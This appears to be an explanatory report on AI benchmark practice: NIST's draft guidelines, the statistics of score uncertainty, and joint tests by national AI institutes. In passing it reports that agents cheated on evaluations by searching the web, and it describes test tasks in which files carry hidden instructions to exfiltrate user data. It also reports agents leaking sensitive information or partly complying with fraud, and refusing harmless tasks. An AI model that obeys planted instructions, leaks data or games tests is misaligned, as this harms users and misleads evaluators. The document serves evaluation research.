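NIST's draft guideline on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result, but leaves the choice to the tester. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, wrote it for technical staff at companies that build or use AI, and for outside testers. The draft sets out nine practices in three groups.

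Suppose a company wants a language model to run its IT help desk. Employees write in when they can't log in or need new software, and the model can look up accounts, reset passwords and order equipment. The company must decide whether to let the model work without supervision.

### Choosing what to measure

The first practice is to define the objective. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), testers should write down both the ability they want to measure (the construct) and how they will use the result. For example, "How good is the model at IT support?" is too vague, while "Can the model resolve common requests correctly enough to work alone?" specifies an ability and the decision that depends on it. Decades of validity theory support this advice, since Messick and Kane both tied validity to a particular use of a score.

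Under the same practice, CAISI says high-stakes assessments may measure a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average, and calls worst-case measurement an emerging practice. At the help desk, the worst case might be the model resetting an employee's password for an impostor.

The second practice is to select benchmarks and record what each one measures, and whether it does so directly or by proxy. τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer service conversations, is closer to the help desk's job than a quiz about computer networks. But it is still a proxy, because its tasks include charges and refunds, which the help desk never handles. A test built from the company's own old tickets would be more direct and carry less risk of contamination, which the draft covers under this practice.

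According to Smith, CAISI considers automated benchmarks most useful when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable. They work less well when the judgment is subjective, the task keeps changing or a person takes part. For example, a program can check whether the model reset the right password, but it can't easily check whether an employee understood the instructions.

### Running the test

The third practice is to design the protocol, meaning the prompts, tools, limits and scoring rules. CAISI's four principles for this are comparability between models, external validity, control of costs, and getting good performance out of the model. These can conflict. If the company gives two models identical instructions, they are simple to compare, but one may do badly only because the instructions suit the other. More reasoning time can raise the scores, but the result is misleading if the company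 won't pay for that time once the help desk opens. Which principle should take priority depends on the claim the company wants to make, so an experiment can't settle it, but the company can vary the prompts and settings and report how much the score changes.

Smith reports that CAISI treats internet access as an especially important setting because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. CAISI had seen cheating in its own work, and NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the centre built AI tools that read its test records to find and fix examples of cheating. This is good evidence that testers should look for cheating, but it doesn't establish how often cheating distorts a typical benchmark.

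The other practices in this group concern carrying out the test. The corresponding steps in the NAAIMES guidance, which builds on the draft, are writing the evaluation code, running it while tracking the results, and debugging it. A marking program might reject "I have reset your password" because it expects "password reset complete", and the company would then be measuring its own program's mistakes.

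### Analysing and reporting the results

The seventh practice, statistical analysis, has the firmest scientific basis. Testers should report confidence intervals or standard errors, and the draft draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, an established guide to measurement uncertainty. It separates two sources of variation: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. (NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication, develops the statistics.)

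Suppose the company draws 100 old tickets at random and has two models attempt each ticket five times. Model A always solves the same 70 tickets and always fails the other 30. Model B has a 70% chance of solving any ticket on any attempt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Tickets solved all five times | 70 | About 17 |
| Tickets solved at least once | 70 | Nearly all 100 |
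| Approximate 95% interval for success on all tickets | 61% to 79% | 66% to 74% |

The repeated attempts narrow the interval for model B, whose results vary from one attempt to the next. They don't narrow it for model A, because the only uncertainty about A is whether the company happened to draw easy tickets. The company needs to test more tickets to reduce that uncertainty.

Under the last two practices, testers should share the details of the test, consider giving results for individual items as well as totals, and make only qualified claims. The company could say that the model resolved 70% of a sample of its old tickets with a given set of tools, but not that it "can do IT support". CAISI also recommends releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, and labels this another emerging practice.

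### Which practices are established

CAISI calls the practices "preliminary" and asked commenters which were "emerging" and which were existing best practices, so it was hardly presenting the draft as a record of scientific consensus. The practices reflect, in NIST's words, the centre's "experience partnering with leading U.S. AI organizations" as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. Outsiders can't check lessons from confidential work with companies the way they can recalculate a confidence interval.

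The answers to the question could have served as a rough survey of the field, but CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments. The public may be able to obtain them on request, and the main criticisms are public because the commenters released them.

#### Reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on average success. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled server failures but had trouble with rewordings of the same request. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong.

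The Princeton group wants CAISI to make reliability a fifth principle of test design and to require repeated runs. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which is too narrow. In the help-desk example, the company could learn which kinds of ticket model A fails on and send those to a person, but it couldn't do the same for model B, which might fail on any ticket.

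The researchers also argue that aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial control all arrived at the same four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They call this strong evidence that the dimensions are fundamental. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because engineers in these industries may have learned from one another. Their own tests are more persuasive, though the researchers used few benchmarks and call the findings preliminary.

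Their comment also supports two of CAISI's practices, debugging evaluations and reading transcripts. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known marking errors, the agents' predictability scores improved in almost every case. By reading transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in τ-bench. They could not have learned this from the final scores.

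#### Discrimination

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had applied the draft to models that recommend houses, to test whether they steered buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that testers make the most important decisions at the start, when they define what to measure, and that a well-run test can still miss the worst harms.

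The help desk's overall score could hide poor results for some employees. If employees who write fluent English send three-quarters of the tickets, and the model resolves 80% of those tickets but only 40% of the rest, its overall score is 70%. The company could report a correct confidence interval for that score and never notice the difference between the two groups.

The groups want CAISI to require tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in fields such as housing, lending and employment, with separate results for each protected group. A voluntary guideline could only recommend this. Which groups deserve separate results is a legal and political question, but experiments can show whether a benchmark can detect discrimination. The letter contains no figures from the housing test, but the groups report that manual checks caught false statements and faulty prompts that the automated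 scoring had missed.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft doesn't discuss when to repeat a test after a model changes, or how to use the results for certification, which needs a pass mark. The help-desk company would still have to decide for itself whether 70% is good enough.

#### A draft already in use

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, so outsiders cannot tell which criticisms it accepted. The Network's July 2026 guidance already links to the initial public draft, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), cites NIST AI 800-2 as a source of best practice on disclosure. If NIST later corrects the draft, these bodies will have to notice the changes and revise their own texts.

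### TEVV-Athlon, a test that each organisation builds

In August 2026 NIST released a second draft, NIST AI 200-2, which gives organisations even more freedom. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) treats evaluation as the general term. Testing is one method of evaluation and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, such as a contract that promises replies within ten seconds. Validation checks whether the system meets the user's needs, such as getting locked-out employees back to work.

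NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation puts a system through "events" and uses "tools", which together produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The help-desk company might choose three events: a benchmark of old tickets, an exercise in which colleagues try to obtain each other's passwords, and a month-long trial with twenty employees. Its tools might include a questionnaire and a program that reads the system's logs. The blocks might cover correct answers, resistance to impostors and lost working time.

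Under NIST's framework, each organisation chooses its own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". Two companies could follow the method faithfully, test the same model and get results that nobody can compare. They would share a procedure and a vocabulary, but the vocabulary is unsettled, since NIST asked commenters how to define the four words in TEVV.

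Validity theory partly supports this freedom, because a hospital and a help desk use a model for different purposes and so need different evidence. But the freedom also lets a company that wants to deploy a model leave out the event it expects the model to fail. A buyer or regulator who relied on the results would need to know who chose the events and what they had rejected. NIST still uses uniform tests in its AITE programme, which runs models on data that their developers have not seen.

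### Zero drafts

NIST also writes early versions of formal standards. Under the Zero Drafts project, which began in March 2025, it picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a text that is as complete as possible. It then submits the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the text as a project and SC 42 accepts it, the usual ballots follow.

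NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered: TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification, and validation) and the documentation of datasets and models. The first full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), appeared in July 2026. It already uses ISO's language, in which "shall" marks a condition for claiming conformity. For TEVV, NIST has published the outline and set up a task group to help with the draft.

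#### As a route from research to standards

One advantage of the project is that anyone can email NIST, whereas only national standards bodies can vote in SC 42. NIST also says it picks topics with a "science-backed body of work", and it has sometimes held back where that work is thin. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz cover datasets and models but leave out whole AI systems, because they found too little literature on how to document them.

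The TEVV outline is cautious and includes little about methods. NIST ranks testing methods among the topics ready for standards, but in the outline it judges that the field is changing too fast for specific technical requirements and leaves current methods to an appendix. A standard based on this outline would spread shared terms and a way of planning tests, but few findings about which tests work.

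Business groups liked this restraint. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, praised NIST for not "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Scientific caution and a wish to avoid costs would both lead to this text, so a reader can't tell from it how much each mattered. The restraint is still reasonable, given how little agreement there is on methods.

Some of the discussion also takes place in private. The NIST AI Consortium, a research partnership open to organisations from any country but not to individuals, has a task group for the TEVV draft. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may publicly describe their role only in wording that NIST has approved, and must submit any opinion article to NIST for clearance. These rules would make it hard for a member to say publicly that the group had ignored good evidence.

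#### As a way to set the starting text

A complete first draft gives its author an advantage. Delegates from other countries can change any clause, but only by writing an alternative and winning support for it before the project's deadline. If NIST's draft divides evaluation into verification, validation and testing, delegates will probably argue about how to word these categories rather than whether to use them.

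In the 2025 outline, NIST expected to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor". A year later, Amironesei and Dunietz wrote that NIST expected "to contribute heavily", though as "just one voice among many". These statements are compatible, since NIST would have no extra vote. But a contributor who wrote the first draft and works on every revision has more influence than most.

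The American government also has a stated purpose for the project besides spreading research. Slides from March (NIST, 2026) list the zero drafts under an instruction to use the US position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" approaches to governance that promote innovation. That doesn't make the procedure unfair, since every standard starts with somebody's text, other countries can propose their own, and SC 42 can refuse NIST's. The advantage of supplying the first draft would matter most if few other countries had the staff to write a rival one. No zero draft appears to have reached SC 42 yet, so nobody can measure how much of NIST's wording survives.

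### Directions from the White House

In July 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. The plan directs NIST to publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems, and NIST lists AI 800-2 as a response. Politicians therefore helped decide that NIST would write a guideline on evaluation. This is ordinary for a government agency and is no reason to doubt the advice about confidence intervals.

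The plan also instructs NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's slides give no scientific reason for the change. Leaving a possible harm out of a list of risks is as much a value judgment as including it, though one could defend these omissions on the ground that the subjects are politically contested and don't belong in technical guidance.

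NIST AI 800-2 cites the framework, which treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The instruction doesn't affect that principle or the statistics, but it could affect the first practice, where testers decide which harms to look for. The civil rights groups wanted more guidance on that step. Testing for unlawful discrimination differs from promoting diversity, so NIST could follow the instruction and still accept their proposal. No public evidence shows that NIST changed any passage of AI 800-2 for political reasons.

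In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work, and does not appear to have published it since. Misinformation remains a subject of NIST's research. In July the Consortium's plans included a group, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm, to explore "scalable solutions to misinformation" in language models.

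## What a benchmark score estimates: NIST's statistical model

A tester who gives a model 198 science questions may want to know how well it does on those questions, or how well it would do on all the similar questions someone could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, a companion to its draft on benchmark practice.

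The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but its margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

### Two formulas

Suppose a benchmark has *n* items and a model attempts each one *k* times. The model's success rate can differ between items, perhaps 95% on one and 20% on another. *B* is the variance of these success rates between items. *W* is the average variance within items, which arises because the model can answer the same item differently on different attempts. An item adds nothing to *W* if the model always gets it right, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time.

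If the items are independent, the variance of the average score is:

- *W*/(*nk*) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) as an estimate of generalized accuracy

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the first formula, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the second. The first formula omits *B* because the items stay the same, so the choice of items adds no random error. More attempts reduce only the *W* term. More items reduce both terms, but the number of items is usually fixed, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out.

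GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. Suppose a model attempts each of them ten times and averages 70%, with *B* = 0.12 and *W* = 0.09. (When answers are simply right or wrong, the two must add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.)

| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.09/1,980 = 0.000045 | 0.12/198 + 0.09/1,980 = 0.00065 |
| Standard error (the square root) | 0.67 points | 2.55 points |
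| 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) | ±1.3 points | ±5.0 points |

With a thousand attempts at each item, the first margin would shrink to about 0.1 points, but the second would still be 4.8 points. Reducing the second to 1.3 points would require nearly 3,000 items.

A tester can also make the first margin almost disappear by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model gives more or less the same answer every time, so *W* is close to zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. In his example of a true-or-false test, doing so triples *B*, because an item that the model got right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right. This makes the score a worse guide to other questions, even though it looks more precise.

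### A three-point lead

Suppose a second model scores 73% on the same 198 items, with roughly the same *B* and *W*. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, their variances add, and the margin for the difference is 1.9 points on these items and 7.1 points on all questions of the same kind. The second model is clearly better on the benchmark, but its lead could be an accident of which items the benchmark contains and might not hold on other questions.

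The tester can reduce the margin of error by comparing the models item by item. If the same items are hard for both models, much of the variation between items cancels out. The variance of the difference is 2*B*(1 − *r*)/*n* + 2*W*/(*nk*), where *r* is the correlation between the two models' success rates on the items. With *r* = 0.5, the margin of error beyond the benchmark is 5.2 points, so the lead is still not significant. It becomes significant only if *r* is above about 0.88.

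Correlations that high may not be rare. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar scores tend to succeed on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that the gap between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant if the tester compares only their total scores from single runs. If the tester compares the models question by question and averages over repeated answers, two to four points is enough. A tester may therefore be able to show that a three-point lead is significant, but only with the results for each question.

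This gives a statistical reason for the advice in NIST AI 800-2 to consider publishing results by item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes requiring such releases. Evaluators can also use the same mathematics to plan tests. Under Miller's assumptions, which include *r* = 0.5 and no variation within items, a benchmark needs about 969 independent items to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

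### How the mixed model works

Keller and colleagues compare these averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. A simple version has five steps:

1. Each answer is right or wrong, and model *i* answers item *j* correctly with probability *p*.
2. The logit link turns this probability into log-odds: logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 99% becomes 4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can never produce a probability above 100%.
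3. Each model has an effect *a*, which stands for its ability.
4. Each item has a difficulty *d*, and logit(*p*) = *a* − *d*. The difficulty is a "random" effect, which means that the statistician treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how wide the curve is.
5. A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers. Generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over the whole bell curve.

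For two models with abilities of 0.85 and 1.20, the equation gives these success rates:

| Item | Difficulty | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 86% | 90% |
| Average | 0 | 70% | 77% |
| Hard | 1 | 46% | 55% |

The second model leads by 0.35 in log-odds on every item, but by four percentage points on the easy item and nine on the hard one. The first model averages 68% over the three items but scores 70% on the item of average difficulty, which is why the last step averages over all difficulties.

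The bell curve also limits extreme estimates. If every model failed an item on every attempt, the raw data would suggest that the item was infinitely hard. The GLMM gives it a high but finite difficulty, because the bell curve makes a difficulty far from the others improbable.

The equation is the simplest form of item response theory, which psychologists use to jointly estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions. It assumes that the items keep the same order of difficulty for every model, which would be wrong if one model had trained mainly on chemistry and another on law. More elaborate versions allow some items to distinguish strong models from weak ones better than others do, so two models with the same number of right answers can have different estimated abilities. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) argues that ability in this sense can be a more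 robust notion of capability than accuracy.

### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in several languages). They also used simulated data, which let them compare the estimates with a known true accuracy.

Many testers divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example above, with one attempt at each item, it would give a margin of 6.4 points, but the correct margin for benchmark accuracy is 4.2. On GPQA-Diamond, repeated attempts gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.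 The GLMM gave the narrowest intervals and much the same estimates. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as in the three-point example. The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions, though NIST says the model allows some checks on them.

GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the language models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers had labelled each question as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or expert level, but the three groups had almost the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Giving the questions to people at each level would help decide between these explanations.

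A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered any given question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their success varied more from one question to another, a difference the averages don't show. More attempts at each question would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

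The item difficulties deserve more caution than the average scores. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions with data from six benchmarks. They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. NIST's analysis used 22 models, which is a small number by the standards of human testing.

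CAISI's results show why a tester should state which quantity a score estimates. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports GPQA-Diamond scores of 95.5% for GPT-5.5 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, with standard errors of 1.5 and 2.0 points. These standard errors match the usual formula for 198 independent items, so they are appropriate for estimating generalized accuracy. If the two models' answers are not paired by question, the 4.6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 4.9 points and falls just short of statistical significance.

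The same assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 98.6% on a set of 30 mathematics problems, with a standard error of 0.8 points. That standard error is consistent with counting seven attempts at each problem as 210 separate problems. Miller warns against this pooling because answers to the same question are not independent. A score of 98.6% on 210 attempts means three mistakes. The correct standard error for generalized accuracy would be about 0.8 points if the mistakes fell on three different problems, but about 1.4 points if they all fell on one. GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems and has a standard error of 0.0, although 30 problems can't show that a model would never fail on another. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard methods usually make error bars far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items.

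### Are the items a random sample?

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are random draws from a wider population. If the help-desk company draws 100 tickets at random from its archive, the assumption is true and the population is the archive. Most benchmarks have no comparable archive to draw from. Bean and colleagues found random or stratified sampling (random draws within each category) in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

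Experts wrote the GPQA questions, and the Diamond set contains those that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The questions weren't sampled from a list of all science questions, because no such list exists. At best, they represent the questions that similar writers would produce and that would pass the same filter. Few users of the benchmark would have chosen that population. Miller acknowledges the difficulty and calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) likewise says that a fixed set of tasks makes it hard to reason about performance beyond the benchmark.

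A tester who drops the assumption and reports only benchmark accuracy has a bigger problem, because hardly anyone cares about those 198 questions for their own sake. Wang's exceptions include a driving theory test with published questions and a famous unsolved problem. For most other purposes, the wider margin of error is best read as a minimum, because it accounts for chance in which items were drawn but not for bias in how people wrote or selected them. If the writers favoured puzzles that current models fail, ten thousand more questions from the same writers would narrow the margin without removing the bias.

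Researchers can test part of the assumption by writing new items in the same way and comparing scores, as they did for GSM8K. If a model does much worse on the new items, as some did on GSM8K, the published items may have leaked into its training data, which would make them an unfair sample for that model.

The assumption that questions are independent can also fail. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, one model's standard error tripled. Grading can add further error, because a language model used as a grader may favour certain systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only additional graders, not extra test items, reduce that error.

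### What the evaluator must choose

Once evaluators have fixed the population and the sampling method, mathematics determines the correct margin of error, and simulations can reveal a wrong formula. But evaluators choose the population themselves, and NIST lets them pick the accuracy that suits their purpose, asking only that they make the choice explicit.

Part of the choice is which effects to treat as random. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a random effect for each prompt, which allows conclusions about similar prompts. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The analysis treats the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so its conclusions can extend to other papers of the same kind but not to other questions.

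The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any margin of error. In spring 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and estimated its ability with the equation from the table above, logit(*p*) = *a* − *d*. CAISI concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, the model looked as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

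CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results. But it still had to choose how to weight them, and it gave five subject areas equal weight. Abstract reasoning, with one benchmark, therefore counted as much as mathematics, with three. DeepSeek's model did badly on the abstract reasoning benchmark and slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics benchmarks. In a simple average of the nine published scores, it trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points if the subject areas count equally and by 4.8 points if the benchmarks do. A buyer who wants a model for mathematics has good reason to prefer weighting the benchmarks equally, or ignoring abstract reasoning altogether.

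## Joint tests by national institutes and the guidance that followed

A margin of error allows for luck in the choice of questions and in a model's answers, but not for differences between testers. Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and report different scores because one cut off long answers or wrote clearer instructions. Since 2024 the institutes in the Network have run several tests together, partly to learn how large such differences are.

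The idea comes from metrology, the science of measurement. A steelmaker might send pieces of one bar to ten laboratories and ask each for the carbon content. If every laboratory gets nearly the same figure each time it repeats the test, but the ten laboratories' figures range from 0.35% to 0.45%, the result depends on which laboratory runs the test. No laboratory could have discovered this alone, because its own results were consistent. Metrologists call agreement within one laboratory repeatability and agreement between laboratories reproducibility.

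The Network also had a practical reason to want reproducible tests. In November 2024 the European Commission described the eventual aim as "complementary testing" among the members. Presumably one institute could then rely on another's results, which makes sense only if its own tests would have given roughly the same results.

| Exercise | Members that took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
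| Pilot, November 2024 | The US, the UK and Singapore, with input from others | One model on three public benchmarks |
| Second exercise, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, the UK, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Whether models follow safety rules in several languages |
| Third exercise, July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks |
| Bilateral exercise, January and June 2026 | South Korea and Singapore | AI agents handling sensitive data in office work and customer service |

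The United States helped to lead the pilot but does not appear among the participants in any later exercise.

### Three institutes test one model

The three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models from one another. The institutes chose them anyway because they wanted to study the process of joint testing.

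On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, they deliberately worded their instructions differently.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Method on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
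| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

(The SQuAD2.0 figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.)

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, although the two institutes had used the same eight examples. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score came within 0.2 points of the American score.

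The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, and the institutes do not explain why. Each published a margin of about half a point, which matches the usual standard error for the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. That standard error mostly measures how much a score could vary with the choice of questions. Both institutes used the same questions, so this variation can't explain the gap.

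The 9.4-point spread on SQuAD2.0 is harder to remove because each score is correct for the instructions that produced it. A reader who thought the scores of 73 and 83 came from two different models would have judged the second model much better. The institutes concluded that the right amount of work on prompts depends on the purpose of the test, and that scores from several approaches describe a model more fully than a single score.

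Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, a set of academic questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute wrote its examples of reasoning in English even for questions in other languages, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

The GSM8K result has a weakness that metrologists know well. Testers who can see each other's scores have a reason to look for faults only until the scores agree. If all three institutes had made the same mistake at the start, their scores would have matched and they might never have read the transcripts. Organisers of laboratory comparisons often collect every result before any participant sees the others'. For future tests, the institutes discussed preregistration, a related precaution in which testers record their methods before they begin.

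### Nine members test languages and agents

In the second exercise, members tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work. They used conversational tasks and a single language model as an automatic grader, or judge.

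The third exercise had two strands. The UK led the strand on cyberattacks, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

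Members of the Singapore-led strand prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two unnamed models acted as agents with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send away the user's data. The rest were harmless requests that could easily go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, followed by human graders.

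Human graders passed the larger model on about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. They passed the smaller one on 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%. The highest pass rates in the second exercise had been about 99%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but they note that the two exercises used different models and topics.

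These pass rates depend on more than safety, because an agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or couldn't use the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. An agent that never leaked anything but used the tools badly could still get a low score. Each rate also comes from a single run on 156 tasks, so a rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight points.

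Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, while other members each translated the tasks and graded the results in one to three languages, so a metrologist would not call this strand a comparison between laboratories. If an agent scored lower in Telugu than in Korean, the cause could be the agent, the translation or the graders. Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's grades in English, which provided a partial check.

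#### Translation

The institutes had translated questions before, but agents also depend on software tools, so they had to decide which parts of the code to translate. They agreed to follow programmers' habits in each language, translating a tool's name only where local programmers would. Mistakes still got through. If a translator gave a customer a Hindi name in the task but left the English name in the database, the agent would search the database for a name that was not there and fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Seah and colleagues report that uneven translation made the safety results less reliable.

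#### Human and automatic graders

The better judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other model disagreed on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

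Seah and colleagues conclude that models are worse evaluators than people. The rate at which models and people disagreed can't establish this by itself, because a disagreement shows that the model was wrong only if the human grade was right. The human graders also disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some marked a doubtful case "not applicable" where others chose pass or fail. The example of the stolen money is better evidence, since few people would defend the models' answer.

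The members also varied some settings. South Korea ran one agent at 11 temperatures between 0 and 1, five times each, and found no significant difference in safety. Larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller versions of the same model, but one larger model did worse than its smaller version on fraud. The Korean team couldn't explain this but suspected that the judge might have mislabelled some failures. Grading errors could also have hidden a small effect of temperature.

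### South Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

The bilateral exercise comes closest to the metrologist's comparison. Both institutes used the same scenarios, the same three models and the same automatic judge, but each built its own software to run the agents. In one scenario, the agent schedules a meeting with an outside company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to consider suing the company.

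Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the first round, in which each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round with 12 scenarios, six from each country. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing. The letters stand for a different set of models in each round.

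| Round and scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, all 11 | A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| | B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| | C | 2.1% | 0% |
| June, six from Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| June, six from South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In January the two institutes ranked the models in the same order, but model A succeeded almost five times as often in Singapore as in South Korea. The Singapore institute attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working. Each success rate may be right for the agent that the institute built, but it does not measure the model alone.

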